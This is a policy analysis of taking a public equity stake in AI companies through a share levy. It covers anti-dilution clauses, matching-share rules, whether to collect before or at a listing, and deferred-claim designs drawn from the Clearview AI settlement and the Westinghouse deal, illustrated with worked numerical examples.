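Investors' contracts commonly protect them if the company later sells shares for less than they paid. Suppose a company has 100 billion shares worth $10 each, and the fund holds 5 billion of them. The company's business then deteriorates, and it sells 20 billion new shares at $5. Without protection, the fund's stake falls from 5 to 4.2 percent.

A *full ratchet* treats the holder as if it had bought at the new price. The fund's 5 billion shares become 10 billion, and its stake rises to 8 percent. The usual formula is gentler and takes account of the size of the round:

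new conversion price = old price × (*A* + *B*)/(*A* + *C*)

Here *A* is the number of shares before the round, *B* the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and *C* the number the company actually issued. In the example, the price becomes $10 × (100 + 10)/(100 + 20), or $9.17. The fund's holding grows to 5.45 billion shares, about 4.5 percent of the company.

Neither version suits a levy very well. If $5 was a fair price, the fund's loss came from the decline of the business, not from the new round. The extra shares would insure the public against that decline at the expense of the other owners, including employees whose shares had just halved in value. The protection also stops working once a company has grown, because insiders can then buy shares far below their current value without paying less than the levy price.

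Investors' existing clauses are a more urgent problem, because the levy itself could trigger them. The company issues the levied shares for nothing, so *B* is zero. For the company in the earlier examples, with 40 preferred and 60 common shares, a 50 percent levy adds 100 shares. The formula then halves the conversion price, so each preferred share converts into two common shares. If the fund's copies of the preferred shares adjust in the same way, the fund still has half the company after conversion, but the investors have 28.6 percent instead of 20, and the founders and employees have 21.4 percent instead of 30. A levy law should state that levied shares do not trigger these clauses.

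### One share for the fund with every share sold

The Senate bill provides the strongest protection. After the first payment, it imposes an additional tax whenever the company issues equity, including shares that employees receive under stock awards. The tax equals half of the total issue, counting the fund's shares, so the company must give the fund one share for every share it issues to anyone else. The matching shares are not taxed, because otherwise each payment would trigger another. Under a 5 percent levy, the company would give the fund one share for every 19 it issues to others.

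Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund owns half. The company raises $10 billion, so it is worth $110 billion. The new investors will pay only if their shares are worth $10 billion after the fund has received its match. The fund's half is worth $55 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the old private holders, who had $50 billion before.

| | Fund | New investors | Old private holders |
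|---|---|---|---|
| 50% levy, before the round | $50 billion | – | $50 billion |
| 50% levy, after | $55 billion | $10 billion | $45 billion |
| 5% levy, before the round | $5 billion | – | $95 billion |
| 5% levy, after | $5.5 billion | $10 billion | $94.5 billion |

The rule is therefore a charge on new capital at the rate of the levy, 50 percent in one case and 5 percent in the other. In general, if a company worth *V* raises *K* under a levy at rate *t*, the old private holders end up with

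(1 − *t*)(*V* + *K*) − *K* = (1 − *t*)*V* − *tK*

They had (1 − *t*)*V* before the round, so they lose *tK*.

Anthropic's listing, for example, raised about $79 billion from new shares, before counting the banks' option to buy more. The charge on that would have been almost $40 billion at 50 percent and about $4 billion at 5 percent. According to Anthropic, existing holders sold another 23.6 million shares in the same offering. Those would have needed no match because the company did not issue them.

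The same charge applies to share-based pay. If a company half owned by the fund pays $2 billion in cash wages, the fund and the private holders each bear $1 billion. Paying the same amount in unmatched shares splits the cost the same way. With the match, the fund's stake keeps its value and the existing private holders bear all $2 billion. On OpenAI's $6 billion of stock pay in 2025, the match would have cost those holders an extra $3 billion if the fund owned 50 percent of the company, or $300 million if it owned 5 percent.

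### Which investments the charge would stop

The figures so far assume that $10 billion of new money adds exactly $10 billion to the company's value. Companies raise money because they expect it to add more. Suppose the $10 billion pays for a data center that adds $15 billion to the company's value. The table shows what each group would hold, in billions of dollars, under a 50 percent levy.

| How the company pays | Fund | Old private holders | New investors or lenders |
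|---|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 50 | 50 | – |
| New shares, no match | 52.5 | 52.5 | 10 |
| New shares with match | 57.5 | 47.5 | 10 |
| Loan | 52.5 | 52.5 | 10 |

The match would give the fund $57.5 billion if the company sold new shares to pay for the data center. But the existing private holders would lose $2.5 billion, so they have good reason to refuse. If they do, the fund stays at $50 billion and is worse off than without the match. The private holders gain only if a $10 billion investment adds more than *K*/(1 − *t*) to the company's value, which is $20 billion under the 50 percent levy. Under a 5 percent levy the threshold is $10.5 billion, and few worthwhile projects would fall short of it.

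A loan avoids the charge, as it avoids the original levy. Some borrowing would do no harm, but a company that borrows for everything is more likely to fail. If the charge led a company to do this, the public would own half of a riskier company.

Companies in trouble cannot always borrow. Suppose a firm worth $5 billion needs $6 billion. With the money it would be worth $11 billion, and the 50 percent rule would leave all private holders together with $5.5 billion. Even if the old holders gave up everything, the new investors could not get a stake worth the $6 billion they put in, at any share price. Raising money can be hard even without the match. OpenAI had raised $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a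 financial adviser's remark that the round had involved "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Under a 50 percent match, those investors would have had to give up $5.5 billion on the first $11 billion.

### The case for matching

Without any protection, a company could undo most of the levy by issuing new shares. The day after giving the fund a 50 percent stake, a company with 100 shares could sell 900 more to its founders for a cent each. The fund's stake would fall to 5 percent, and almost all of its value would have gone to the founders. The fund could sue the directors for favouring themselves, but a lawsuit might take years, and a cleverer company would use a modest discount and a plausible business reason, which would be harder to challenge. A match avoids these disputes because it requires no valuation and no inquiry into who the buyers are.

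Supporters also want the cost to fall on shareholders. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the Senate levy would do this by diluting the value and influence of shareholders' holdings. Their argument is persuasive for capital already invested, because investors cannot take it back. New investors can put their money elsewhere, and if they do, the cost also falls on employees and customers.

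The US government already has a claim that grows when a company issues shares. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reports that it holds warrants to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for a nominal sum. The warrants expire in September 2028. Under Fannie Mae's warrant, published by its regulator, FHFA (2023), the number of shares the Treasury can buy is calculated from the company's share count immediately before exercise, so each share sold to an investor before then entitles the Treasury to almost four more.

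*A Matter of Facts* (Howard on Mortgage Finance, 2025) attributes the companies' low market value, about three times their yearly earnings, partly to uncertainty over how much will go to the Treasury, existing owners and buyers of new shares. The warrants account for only part of that uncertainty, because the Treasury also holds senior preferred stock. Such uncertainty would be a smaller problem under the Senate bill, because investors would know the ratio in advance. By contrast, PitchBook (2026) complains in an analysis of OpenAI that investors can't work out how the OpenAI Foundation's warrant affects their stakes, because the warrant's size is undisclosed.

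### Faults in the bill's wording

The government's stake under the bill could rise above 50 percent, although American Action Forum describes it as permanently fixed at that level. Many companies buy back shares to offset the ones they give to employees. Suppose a company has 100 shares, half of them held by the fund. Every year it issues two shares to employees, gives the fund two, and buys two back from private holders. After ten years the fund has 70 shares and everyone else has 50, so the public owns 58 percent.

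A share split might cause a larger unintended change in ownership. Splitting each share into two should leave everyone's percentage the same, but the bill exempts only the levied shares themselves from the additional tax. If the fund owns half of a company's 100 shares, the bill, read literally, could treat the 100 shares added by the split as a new issue and require 100 more for the fund, which would then own two-thirds of the company. Preferred shares that convert into common shares at a listing raise the same problem. The Treasury could exempt both by regulation, but it would be safer for Congress to do so in the law.

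### Narrower rules

A top-up that applied only to sales below market value would exempt fairly priced funding rounds, but the market value of an unlisted company is hard to prove. Dina reported that OpenAI's own valuation in September 2026 was $300 billion above the $1.2 trillion that investors offered. Selling $30 billion of shares at the investors' price would have cost a fund with a 5 percent stake about $400 million if OpenAI's valuation was right, and nothing if the investors' was.

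Giving the fund a transferable right to buy new shares would avoid this dispute. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $3 billion each, and the fund owns five. The company sells 20 new shares to its founders at half price, raising $30 billion. Each share is then worth $2.75 billion, so the fund has lost $1.25 billion. If the fund had the right to buy one of the 20 new shares, it would pay $1.5 billion for something worth $2.75 billion and recover the whole loss. If it had no cash, it could sell the right to an outside investor for up to $1.25 billion. When new shares are sold at a fair price, the right is worth little, and the fund has little to recover.

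This works only if the fund or its buyer gets the same deal as everyone else, including any side agreements. A founder, for example, might buy shares at a low price and call the discount a bonus. The law would therefore need to keep the full match for sales to insiders on terms that outsiders cannot get. It should not treat every existing shareholder as an insider, since existing investors often put up much of the money in later rounds.

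Ordinary staff share awards could be exempt from matching up to a yearly limit. OpenAI's $6 billion of stock pay was about 0.7 percent of its reported $830 billion valuation. Ten years of unmatched awards at that pace would reduce a 5 percent stake to about 4.7 percent, a small reduction that is worth accepting to let the company pay its staff in shares. Awards to founders and directors should still be matched, or they would become the easiest way to avoid the levy.

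Forward Future, a newsletter, instead proposes giving the public new shares every year, whether or not a company raises money. If a company sells 10 percent of itself every year, a yearly grant equal to about 0.53 percent of its shares would keep the fund at 5 percent. Companies would have no reason to borrow instead of selling shares, because they would owe the grant either way. But if a company sold no shares, the fund's stake in it would grow to about 7 percent in four years. With yearly grants, Congress would be replacing a one-time levy with an annual tax on the company's value.

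## Deciding whether to collect now or wait for a listing

A government can also avoid dilution from funding rounds by collecting nothing until the company lists. If the law gave the public 5 percent of all shares that exist when trading begins, no earlier round could reduce that percentage, and the fund would receive shares with a market price. Until then the fund would own nothing, and the company's directors would decide how long it waited.

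### The case for waiting

Few people have argued for deferring an AI levy in particular, so most of the case for waiting comes from work on other taxes. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax would tax billionaires every year on the rise in value of their listed shares, but would tax assets without a market price, such as a stake in an unlisted business, only when they are sold. According to a summary from Senator Fetterman's office (2025), this simplifies compliance because nobody has to value those assets every year.

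After a listing, the fund's accountants and the courts could value the shares at the market price instead of using an appraisal. The federal government had a market price available in August 2025, when it converted $8.9 billion of grants into a 10 percent stake in Intel, a listed chipmaker (Universal Asset Owners, *The State Buys In*, 2026).

A listing also forces a company to publish audited accounts and describe its shares. The public learned about Anthropic's $108.6 billion of convertible notes and its five classes of stock from the registration statement. A tax authority could demand the same documents from an unlisted company, but outside analysts could not check how the authority interpreted them. The fund could also sell listed shares once any lock-up ended.

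Bearer-Friend and Polcz's argument gives a legal reason to wait, although they don't draw that conclusion themselves. They think the hardest part of defending a levy in shares against a takings claim is showing that the shares are fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as another. No court has decided whether listed shares count as fungible, but people in finance generally treat them as equivalent to cash. Their essay *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells because the shells were "ordinary articles of commerce". Listed shares fit that description better than preferred shares that holders can't sell without the company's permission.

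Waiting for a listing would disrupt fundraising less, because the company would not have to amend its charter, argue with investors about their anti-dilution clauses or admit a new shareholder in the middle of a round. But investors would know about the deferred levy and would still pay less for their shares today. If the state will take 5 percent at the listing, a share otherwise worth $100 is worth about $95 now.

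### The case for collecting now

Bearer-Friend and Polcz are the main advocates of collecting early. They would impose their tax in the year Congress enacts it, or even retroactively to catch companies that had tried to avoid it. The U.S. Senate bill would not wait for a listing either. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favours progressive taxes, published *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026). The brief endorses no particular AI tax, but it warns Congress against waiting until the changes AI brings are "already entrenched".

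The most obvious risk of waiting is that the company may never list. It might stay private for decades or sell itself to a larger company, and a claim payable only on a listing would then be worth nothing. The company could also distribute much of its profit to private shareholders before it lists.

A later Congress might also repeal the claim. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that the voluntary stake OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed "could be unwound by this administration or the next". A claim written into law would be more secure than a contract, but Congress could still cancel it before anyone received any money. Taking shares away from a fund that already paid dividends would be much harder. Universal Asset Owners makes this point about Alaska, where the yearly payment gives households something to defend. An AI fund might have little to pay out at first, so this protection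 would take time to develop.

A fund that collects shares before a company lists can also vote before then. A fund with half of every share class could probably have stopped Anthropic from creating the founders' controlling share just before its listing, though a fund with 5 percent could not have.

Some companies might prefer to hand over equity before they list. Universal Asset Owners, which sells research to large investors, suggests that a public stake could make an AI developer harder to attack or tax, and so support its valuation when it lists. If that is right, shareholders would recover part of the cost of the levy through a higher listing price. This is speculation, but it would help explain why OpenAI offered a stake before anyone forced it to.

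The government would have a conflict of interest whether it collected now or waited, because the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews every registration statement before a listing. If the government already owned shares, it would profit from a high listing price, and if it held a deferred claim, it would collect only if the listing went ahead.

### A sum of money needs interest and a percentage does not

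Suppose Congress assesses a $10 billion levy today and lets the company pay without interest when it lists five years from now. If the company can earn 9 percent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only $6.5 billion today to pay the bill, and each additional year of delay would reduce that amount.

The interest rate determines whether the company gains by delaying. At 4 percent, roughly what the government might pay to borrow, a $10 billion tax debt would grow to $12.2 billion after five years, and the Treasury would lose nothing by waiting. But if the company borrowed $10 billion at the 9 percent Anthropic agreed to pay Broadcom, it would owe $15.4 billion after five years, so owing the tax at 4 percent instead would save it $3.2 billion. To remove that gain, the law would have to set the interest rate at what the company pays private lenders.

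A deferred percentage needs no interest because it grows with the company. If a company worth $1 trillion grows by 10 percent a year, a 5 percent claim rises from $50 billion to about $80 billion in five years, which is the same return the other owners earn. Charging interest would make the company pay twice for the same delay. The exception is money that leaves the company before the listing. If the company pays $100 billion in dividends, the public misses $5 billion, and the law should add that amount to the claim.

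Deferring a levy as a fixed dollar debt can raise a very different sum from deferring it as a percentage of the company. Five percent of Anthropic was worth $8.5 billion just before its September 2025 funding round. If the company had owed that amount at 4 percent annual interest, the debt would have grown to about $8.9 billion when it listed in November 2026. Five percent of the listed company was worth $75 billion. With a deferred percentage, the public gets an owner's return instead of a lender's, and could lose everything.

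### Wyden's charge on deferred gains

Wyden's bill adds interest because it taxes a gain in dollars. When a billionaire sells an asset that has no ready market, he pays the usual tax plus a "deferral recapture amount", which works like interest on the tax he postponed. Wamhoff and colleagues say the aim is to remove the benefit of deferral.

Wyden and two other Democrats introduced the latest version in September 2025. It caps the tax and the charge together at 49 percent of the gain, according to Thomson Reuters' *Dems, Advocacy Orgs Announce Billionaire Tax Plan*. If a gain arose entirely in the first year, with a tax rate of 23.8 percent and interest at 4 percent, the total would reach the cap after about 18 years, and further delay would cost the owner nothing. AI developers usually raise money and list much faster than that, so the cap would seldom matter for them.

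The interest rate matters more. The 2021 version tied it to yields on US Treasury securities, according to *Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2021). That compensates the government for waiting, but a founder whose shares grow by 30 percent a year would still prefer to defer the tax, in effect borrowing from the Treasury at that rate.

The bill would also give founders a reason to avoid a listing, because once a company lists, its founder's shares have a market price and he would owe tax on their growth every year. The 2021 version softened this by letting each taxpayer, when the tax first took effect, treat $1 billion of stock in one listed company as if it had no market. Roll Call's *Wyden details proposed tax on billionaires' unrealized gains* (2021) reported that, according to Wyden's summary, this would help founders keep control. It would have covered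 only 2 percent of a $50 billion holding.

### Five percent now or five percent at the listing

Suppose the state takes 5 percent of a company today and later funding rounds dilute the stake by 30 percent, to 3.5 percent. If the company reaches a value of $1 trillion, the stake is worth $35 billion. If the state instead waits and takes 5 percent when the company lists at that value, it receives a stake worth $50 billion, but the state receives nothing if the company never lists.

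If unlisted shares are worth as much to the fund as listed ones, the early stake is worth $35 billion whether the company lists or not. Waiting is better on average only if 50 times the chance of a listing exceeds 35, meaning a chance above 70 percent. If unlisted shares are worth 40 percent less to the fund because it cannot easily sell them, the early stake is worth $21 billion if the company never lists, and the threshold falls to about 58 percent.

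In general, let *s* be the fraction of the stake that survives dilution and *d* the discount on unlisted shares. Waiting wins if the chance of a listing is greater than

*s*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *sd*)

The calculation assumes that the company is worth $1 trillion whether or not it lists, and whether the state collects early or late. It also assumes that the company pays no dividends in the meantime, that a claim without a listing is worthless, and that only the average result matters to the fund. The 40 percent discount is hypothetical.

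The assumption that a company is worth the same whether or not it lists is the least realistic. Some companies fail to list because they are doing badly, and the state loses little by waiting for them. Others may be so profitable that they never need public investors. The table keeps the value at $1 trillion if the company lists and varies it if it doesn't.

| Value if the company never lists | Threshold without a discount | Threshold with a 40% discount |
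|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 54% | 41% |
| $1 trillion | 70% | 58% |
| $2 trillion | 82% | 74% |

A very profitable AI company that stays private is therefore the worst case for a government that waits for a listing, and it is also the kind of company that supporters of the levy most want to tax.

The threshold must also account for political risk. If the chance of a listing is 90 percent and the chance that Congress leaves the claim alone until then is 75 percent, the public has a 67.5 percent chance of being paid. With no discount on unlisted shares, waiting would then bring an average of $33.75 billion, slightly less than the $35 billion from collecting now.

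Waiting brings in an extra $15 billion partly because a 5 percent levy at the listing also takes 5 percent of whatever later investors have put in. Those investors will pay less for their shares as a result. Congress could get the same final stake by taking 7.1 percent now and letting later rounds dilute it to 5 percent. If it took 5 percent now and required matching shares in every later round, the stake would stay at 5 percent, so waiting could never bring in more.

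Anthropic's funding history is close to the example. A 5 percent stake taken just before the September 2025 round would have been worth $55 billion at the listing, compared with $75 billion for 5 percent taken that day. Waiting would have had the higher expected value if the chance of a listing, as seen in September 2025, was above about 74 percent. By June 2026 the only large share sales still to come were the listing and the suppliers' purchase. Together they diluted existing holders by about 8 percent, so the threshold had risen to about 92 percent.

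The gain from waiting is therefore largest when a company is several years and many funding rounds away from listing, but a listing that distant is also harder to predict.

### Would a levy at the listing keep companies private?

The main objection to waiting for a listing is that a company could avoid the levy by staying private. Under a 5 percent levy, owners who list would keep 95 percent of the company, so they would break even if listing raised its value by 5.3 percent. Under a 50 percent levy, listing would have to double the company's value for them to break even. A government that plans to take half of a company should not wait for it to list, because hardly any owner would list on those terms.

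The objection is much weaker for a 5 percent levy. Owners also dislike holding shares they cannot easily sell. If they value unlisted shares at 10 percent less than listed ones, listing raises the value of their shares by 11 percent, about twice what they need to break even. Merely postponing the listing doesn't reduce a percentage levy, since the state's claim grows with the company. Delay helps the owners only if they expect Congress to repeal the levy or can take money out of the company before it lists.

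Companies already accept some cost to list. Anthropic and its existing holders sold about 980 million shares at $83, and the price closed at just over $97 on the first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The sellers received almost $14 billion less than they would have at the closing price, or about 1 percent of the company's value. This is an imperfect comparison with a levy, because the sellers did not know the closing price in advance and a 5 percent levy would cost about five times as much.

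The law can influence when companies list, as examples outside AI show. Facebook listed in 2012, around the time it would have had to publish its accounts anyway under a rule for companies with more than 500 shareholders. Congress raised the general limit to 2,000 that year. A 1996 law had already made it easier for unlisted companies to raise money from investors in many states. *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (Ewens and Farre-Mensa, 2020) found that the law increased the supply of private money to mature start-ups and helped them stay private longer. Founders used their stronger bargaining position to keep control.

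There is less direct evidence on taxes, because a listing does not normally create a tax bill for shareholders. It often creates one for employees, whose restricted stock units may turn into taxable shares when the company lists. In 2023, when some of its employees' units were close to expiring, the payments company Stripe raised more than $6.5 billion from private investors to buy shares from employees and pay the tax on their awards. It remained unlisted. This shows that a successful company can raise enough private money to manage without a listing, but not that the tax delayed Stripe's listing.

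OpenAI's repeated delays illustrate how hard it would be to prove that a levy had caused a company to postpone its listing. On June 25, 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027 because technology stocks were volatile (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers*, 2026). Four days later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) attributed the possible delay to Sam Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman cited safety, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and said the company felt no pressure to list (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

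The valuation cannot fully explain the delay, because OpenAI had passed $1 trillion in its private round by November, as Deutscher reported, and still did not list. None of these reports cites a levy as a reason, although Sanders had introduced his bill a week before the first of them. His bill would apply to OpenAI whether or not it listed, so delaying would not have helped the company avoid it.

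The need for money limits how long an AI developer can put off a listing. Garfinkle reports that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, so a company can raise a great deal without one. But Anthropic's offering raised about four times what OpenAI is now seeking privately. Primack (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, on the day of the filing, that the large AI companies' revenue was not keeping pace with their spending. A developer in that position would probably accept a 5 percent levy to reach public investors, but a profitable one would have much less reason to.

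### How owners can get cash without listing

Owners of unlisted shares can raise large sums of cash without a listing. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. Companies arrange these sales, called tender offers, to keep their employees. Large holders can also sell privately or borrow against their shares.

These transactions reduce the pressure to list, but most of them don't reduce what the fund would collect. Suppose an early investor sells a tenth of a $1 trillion company to a pension fund. The company still has all its assets, so a 5 percent levy at a later listing is still worth $50 billion. If the buyer expects the levy, it will offer about $95 billion instead of $100 billion, so the investor still bears part of the levy. A loan secured on shares also leaves the company's assets unchanged, although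 it gives a founder cash without a sale and so removes one of his reasons to list.

Buybacks and dividends are different because they take money out of the company. If the same company spends $200 billion buying shares from its founders, the remaining business is worth $800 billion and the 5 percent claim falls to $40 billion. The founders keep the $200 billion free of the levy. A deferred levy therefore has to cover the company's payments to its owners before the listing, but it can exempt ordinary sales between investors.

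### Saez and Zucman's yearly tax

A government could remove the penalty on listing by taxing listed and unlisted companies the same way. The economists Saez and Zucman propose this in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2022). Each G20 country would charge listed companies and large unlisted companies based there 0.2 percent of the value of their stock every year. Companies could pay by issuing new shares.

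Under the Saez and Zucman approach, an unlisted company could hand over 0.2 percent of each class of its shares without a valuation. It would owe the tax whether or not it listed, so the tax would give it no reason to stay private. Wyden's bill would instead allow a delay and add a charge meant to offset it, which suits a tax that individuals pay in cash. The Saez and Zucman approach is the closer model for a levy that companies pay in shares.

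At 0.2 percent a year, the tax would build a public stake in the company slowly. The state would need about 25 years to accumulate 5 percent, without allowing for dilution. Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a one-time tax because even a low yearly rate could eventually give the state control, but at this rate the state would need almost 350 years to own half of the company.

### A law passed between filing and listing

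Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after it published its registration statement. Congress could hardly pass a new tax in that time, so a government that wants to collect at listings needs the law in place before companies file.

OpenAI, which filed in June and expects to list in the first half of 2027, has left Congress much more time. If Congress passed a 5 percent levy in the meantime but applied it only to future listings, OpenAI would owe $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic would owe nothing because it listed in November, and Google, Meta and SpaceX would also owe nothing. OpenAI could fairly complain, and it would have a strong reason to list before the law took effect.

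The law should therefore also cover developers that have already listed. These companies could pay in listed shares immediately, while unlisted companies could pay either immediately or when they list. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's retroactive version would go further by taxing companies according to their position on an earlier date. If Congress chose June 18, 2026, the day Sanders introduced his bill, a company could not reduce its levy by listing or reorganising afterwards.

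The date also determines who bears the cost. Suppose OpenAI lists at $1.25 trillion and sells $60 billion of new shares. If Congress then imposes an unexpected 5 percent levy, the new shareholders lose $3 billion. If they had known about the levy before buying, they would have paid about 5 percent less per share, and the earlier owners would have borne the whole cost.

This gives some support to Bearer-Friend and Polcz's view that Congress has limited time to act. They wrote when both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to list in the autumn. Anthropic has since listed, but a levy on the company is no harder to carry out, because its shares now have a market price. It sold only about 5 percent of the company in the offering, so the earlier owners would still bear most of the cost. But as they sell their shares after the lock-up, more of the cost would fall on people who bought at the market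 price and had no part in the earlier gains.

For OpenAI in December 2026, waiting offers little extra money. If the company completes its $20 billion private round and then sells about 5 percent of itself in a listing, a 5 percent stake taken now would be diluted to about 4.7 percent. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth $58 billion, compared with $62.5 billion for a 5 percent stake taken after the listing. If unlisted shares are not discounted, waiting would be better only if the chance of a listing were above about 93 percent, and OpenAI has already moved its listing from 2026 to 2027. Congress could require the company to issue the shares now but forbid the fund to sell them until after the listing. The fund could then vote its shares immediately and still sell them later at a market price. This would not resolve the legal doubts about collecting unlisted shares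 or prevent disruption to OpenAI's current fundraising.

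## Writing a claim that pays out at a listing or sale

A government that waits for a listing needs a deferred claim, which is a right, fixed now, to receive shares or money later. The wording matters because the company's lawyers may have years to look for a transaction the claim does not cover. The closest example American courts have examined is a privacy settlement with Clearview AI, the face-recognition company.

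### The Clearview AI settlement

Clearview built its database by copying photographs of faces from public websites. People across the United States sued after a newspaper exposé in January 2020. Those in Illinois had the strongest case, because state law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation of its rules on biometric data and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. By October 2021 the database held about ten billion images, and a start-up could not have paid damages on that scale. Settlement talks failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment. When talks resumed in February 2023, both sides accepted that any settlement would have to include a stake in the company.

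Clearview and the plaintiffs agreed on a 23 percent stake after more than six months, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the March 2025 order in which a federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois approved the deal. The mediator thought a much larger stake might scare off the investors Clearview needed, and a much smaller one would not compensate the class, the people on whose behalf the plaintiffs sued. The company was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which put the stake at $51.75 million.

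The class would have received money rather than shares. Schaack's *Injury Equity* (2025) quotes the definition of the claim as a sum equal to the value of a number of common shares, with that number set at 23 percent of Clearview's capitalisation on September 6, 2023. The count treated convertible notes as if they had already become shares. Later investors would dilute the claim just as they would dilute the founders' stakes.

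Clearview would owe the money if it listed, merged, or sold all or nearly all of its assets. A retired judge, appointed as settlement master to act for the class, could instead sell the claim to someone else at a commercially reasonable price or demand cash equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The right to demand cash expired on September 30, 2027. Until then, he could inspect the company's books, interview its managers twice a year, and learn the terms of any private sales of its stock.

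The lawyers would be paid only when money came in, and would take 39.1 percent of it. Each claimant from Illinois would receive ten shares of the remainder, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and every other claimant one.

### What the appeals court decided

On July 13, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval because of this last term. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, explained that every plaintiff who had endorsed the settlement belonged to one of the favoured state groups. Nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share each. All eight original representatives had refused the settlement, and the lawyers had replaced them.

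The court found no inherent problem with paying the class with an equity stake. Two objectors had argued that Clearview might never list or find a buyer. Hamilton answered that any equity settlement carries that uncertainty, and that the alternative was a substantial risk of bankruptcy. The objectors also thought it unfair to make victims depend on the growth of the business that had harmed them. Hamilton called their arguments thoughtful but gave them little weight in this case, because the underlying legal claims were weak and the future of face recognition was a matter for legislatures.

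His one serious concern about the money was the cash option. The trial judge had never examined Clearview's revenue, so she could not say what 17 percent of it would be worth. If the parties return with a similar deal, she will have to make findings on this.

For the cash option to produce $51.75 million, Clearview would need revenue of about $304 million between March 2025 and September 2027, or roughly $120 million a year. That annual figure is more than half the company's January 2024 value, so the cash option was probably worth a good deal less than the stake. The ruling may have reduced its value further. If a new settlement won approval in March 2027 and kept the same deadline, the master could claim a percentage of only six months' revenue.

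A legislature can take well-tested drafting ideas from the case but very little legal support, because Clearview consented to the claim and got a release from lawsuits in return. The judges considered whether the bargain was fair to the class, not whether the government may take equity from a company that objects. A court had just approved the settlement when Bearer-Friend and Polcz cited it as a parallel to their tax, but since July 2026 there has been no approved settlement to cite. The court's acceptance of equity as a form of payment still supports their argument slightly.

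Schaack would allow such settlements only as a last resort, when a company faces an imminent risk of bankruptcy and every other form of payment would leave the class worse off. She worries that a company with better options would treat the delay as a cheap loan. By that standard, a developer with tens of billions of dollars in the bank should not be allowed to defer payment. But under a levy, the state has options that a class of injured people lacks. It can make the claim grow with the company, and it can collect the shares themselves if the company takes too long.

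### Shares, cash or a warrant

The law must first specify what the company will owe. Suppose an unlisted company is worth $1 trillion when Congress passes a levy. The table compares four claims, in billions of dollars, at three possible company values on the day of the listing. The warrant lets the fund buy shares at their price on the day the law passed. The figures ignore dilution.

| Claim | Company worth $500 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
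|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Cash equal to 5% of the value | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| A fixed $50 billion | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Warrant to buy 5% at today's price | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first two look identical, but a company that owes cash has to raise it. Five percent of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion is $62.5 billion, about three-quarters of what Anthropic raised in its offering. A company that owed this much in cash would be listing largely to pay its tax. Cash made sense for Clearview because the beneficiaries were millions of individuals who each expected a small payment and had no use for a fraction of a share, whereas a public wealth fund can hold stock.

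A cash claim also needs a more careful definition. Suppose a company has 100 shares and owes the public the value of 23 of them. If the parties price the shares as though the debt did not exist, the public gets 23 percent of the company. If the price already reflects the debt, the public effectively holds 23 shares out of 123, or 18.7 percent. On a valuation of $225 million, the public would get $51.75 million in the first case and about $42 million in the second. The judges in the Clearview case used the first figure, but a law should include the formula.

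The US government chose something close to a warrant in its deal with Westinghouse, an unlisted maker of nuclear reactors. Cameco (2025), a uranium company that owns 49 percent of Westinghouse, announced the deal on October 28, 2025. The government will arrange financing and help with permits for at least $80 billion of new reactors. In return, it will receive 20 percent of any cash that Westinghouse distributes beyond the first $17.5 billion. The interest vests, or becomes a firm right, only after the government has made a final investment decision and signed contracts to complete the reactors.

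The interest would turn into a five-year warrant at a listing. According to Cameco, the warrant would let the government buy stock equivalent to 20 percent of Westinghouse's public value above $17.5 billion. If Westinghouse were valued at $30 billion, that stock would be worth $2.5 billion, or 8.3 percent of the company. At $100 billion, it would be worth $16.5 billion, or 16.5 percent. Cameco and its partner Brookfield paid about $8 billion for the business in 2023, so its value must more than double from that price before the government collects anything.

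An AI levy could use the same structure. A claim to 20 percent of a company's value above $1 trillion would pay $50 billion if the company were worth $1.25 trillion, less than the $62.5 billion from a flat 5 percent. At $3 trillion it would pay $400 billion instead of $150 billion. Investors would keep everything if the company were worth less than $1 trillion, which should make it easier to raise money, and the public would collect mainly from the enormous successes that motivate these proposals. The weakness is the threshold, because companies would lobby hard over the number and the public might well feel cheated if it received nothing from a company worth $990 billion.

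### ULTRA, a notional share of the proceeds

The tax scholars Galle, Gamage and Shanske proposed a different kind of deferred claim in *Solving the Valuation Challenge* (2023), to tax the wealth of very rich people without valuing their unlisted businesses every year. Under their method, called ULTRA (unliquidated tax reserve accounts), the owner pays nothing while holding the asset. The state records a notional fractional interest in it, without votes or other control, and collects that fraction of the proceeds when the owner sells.

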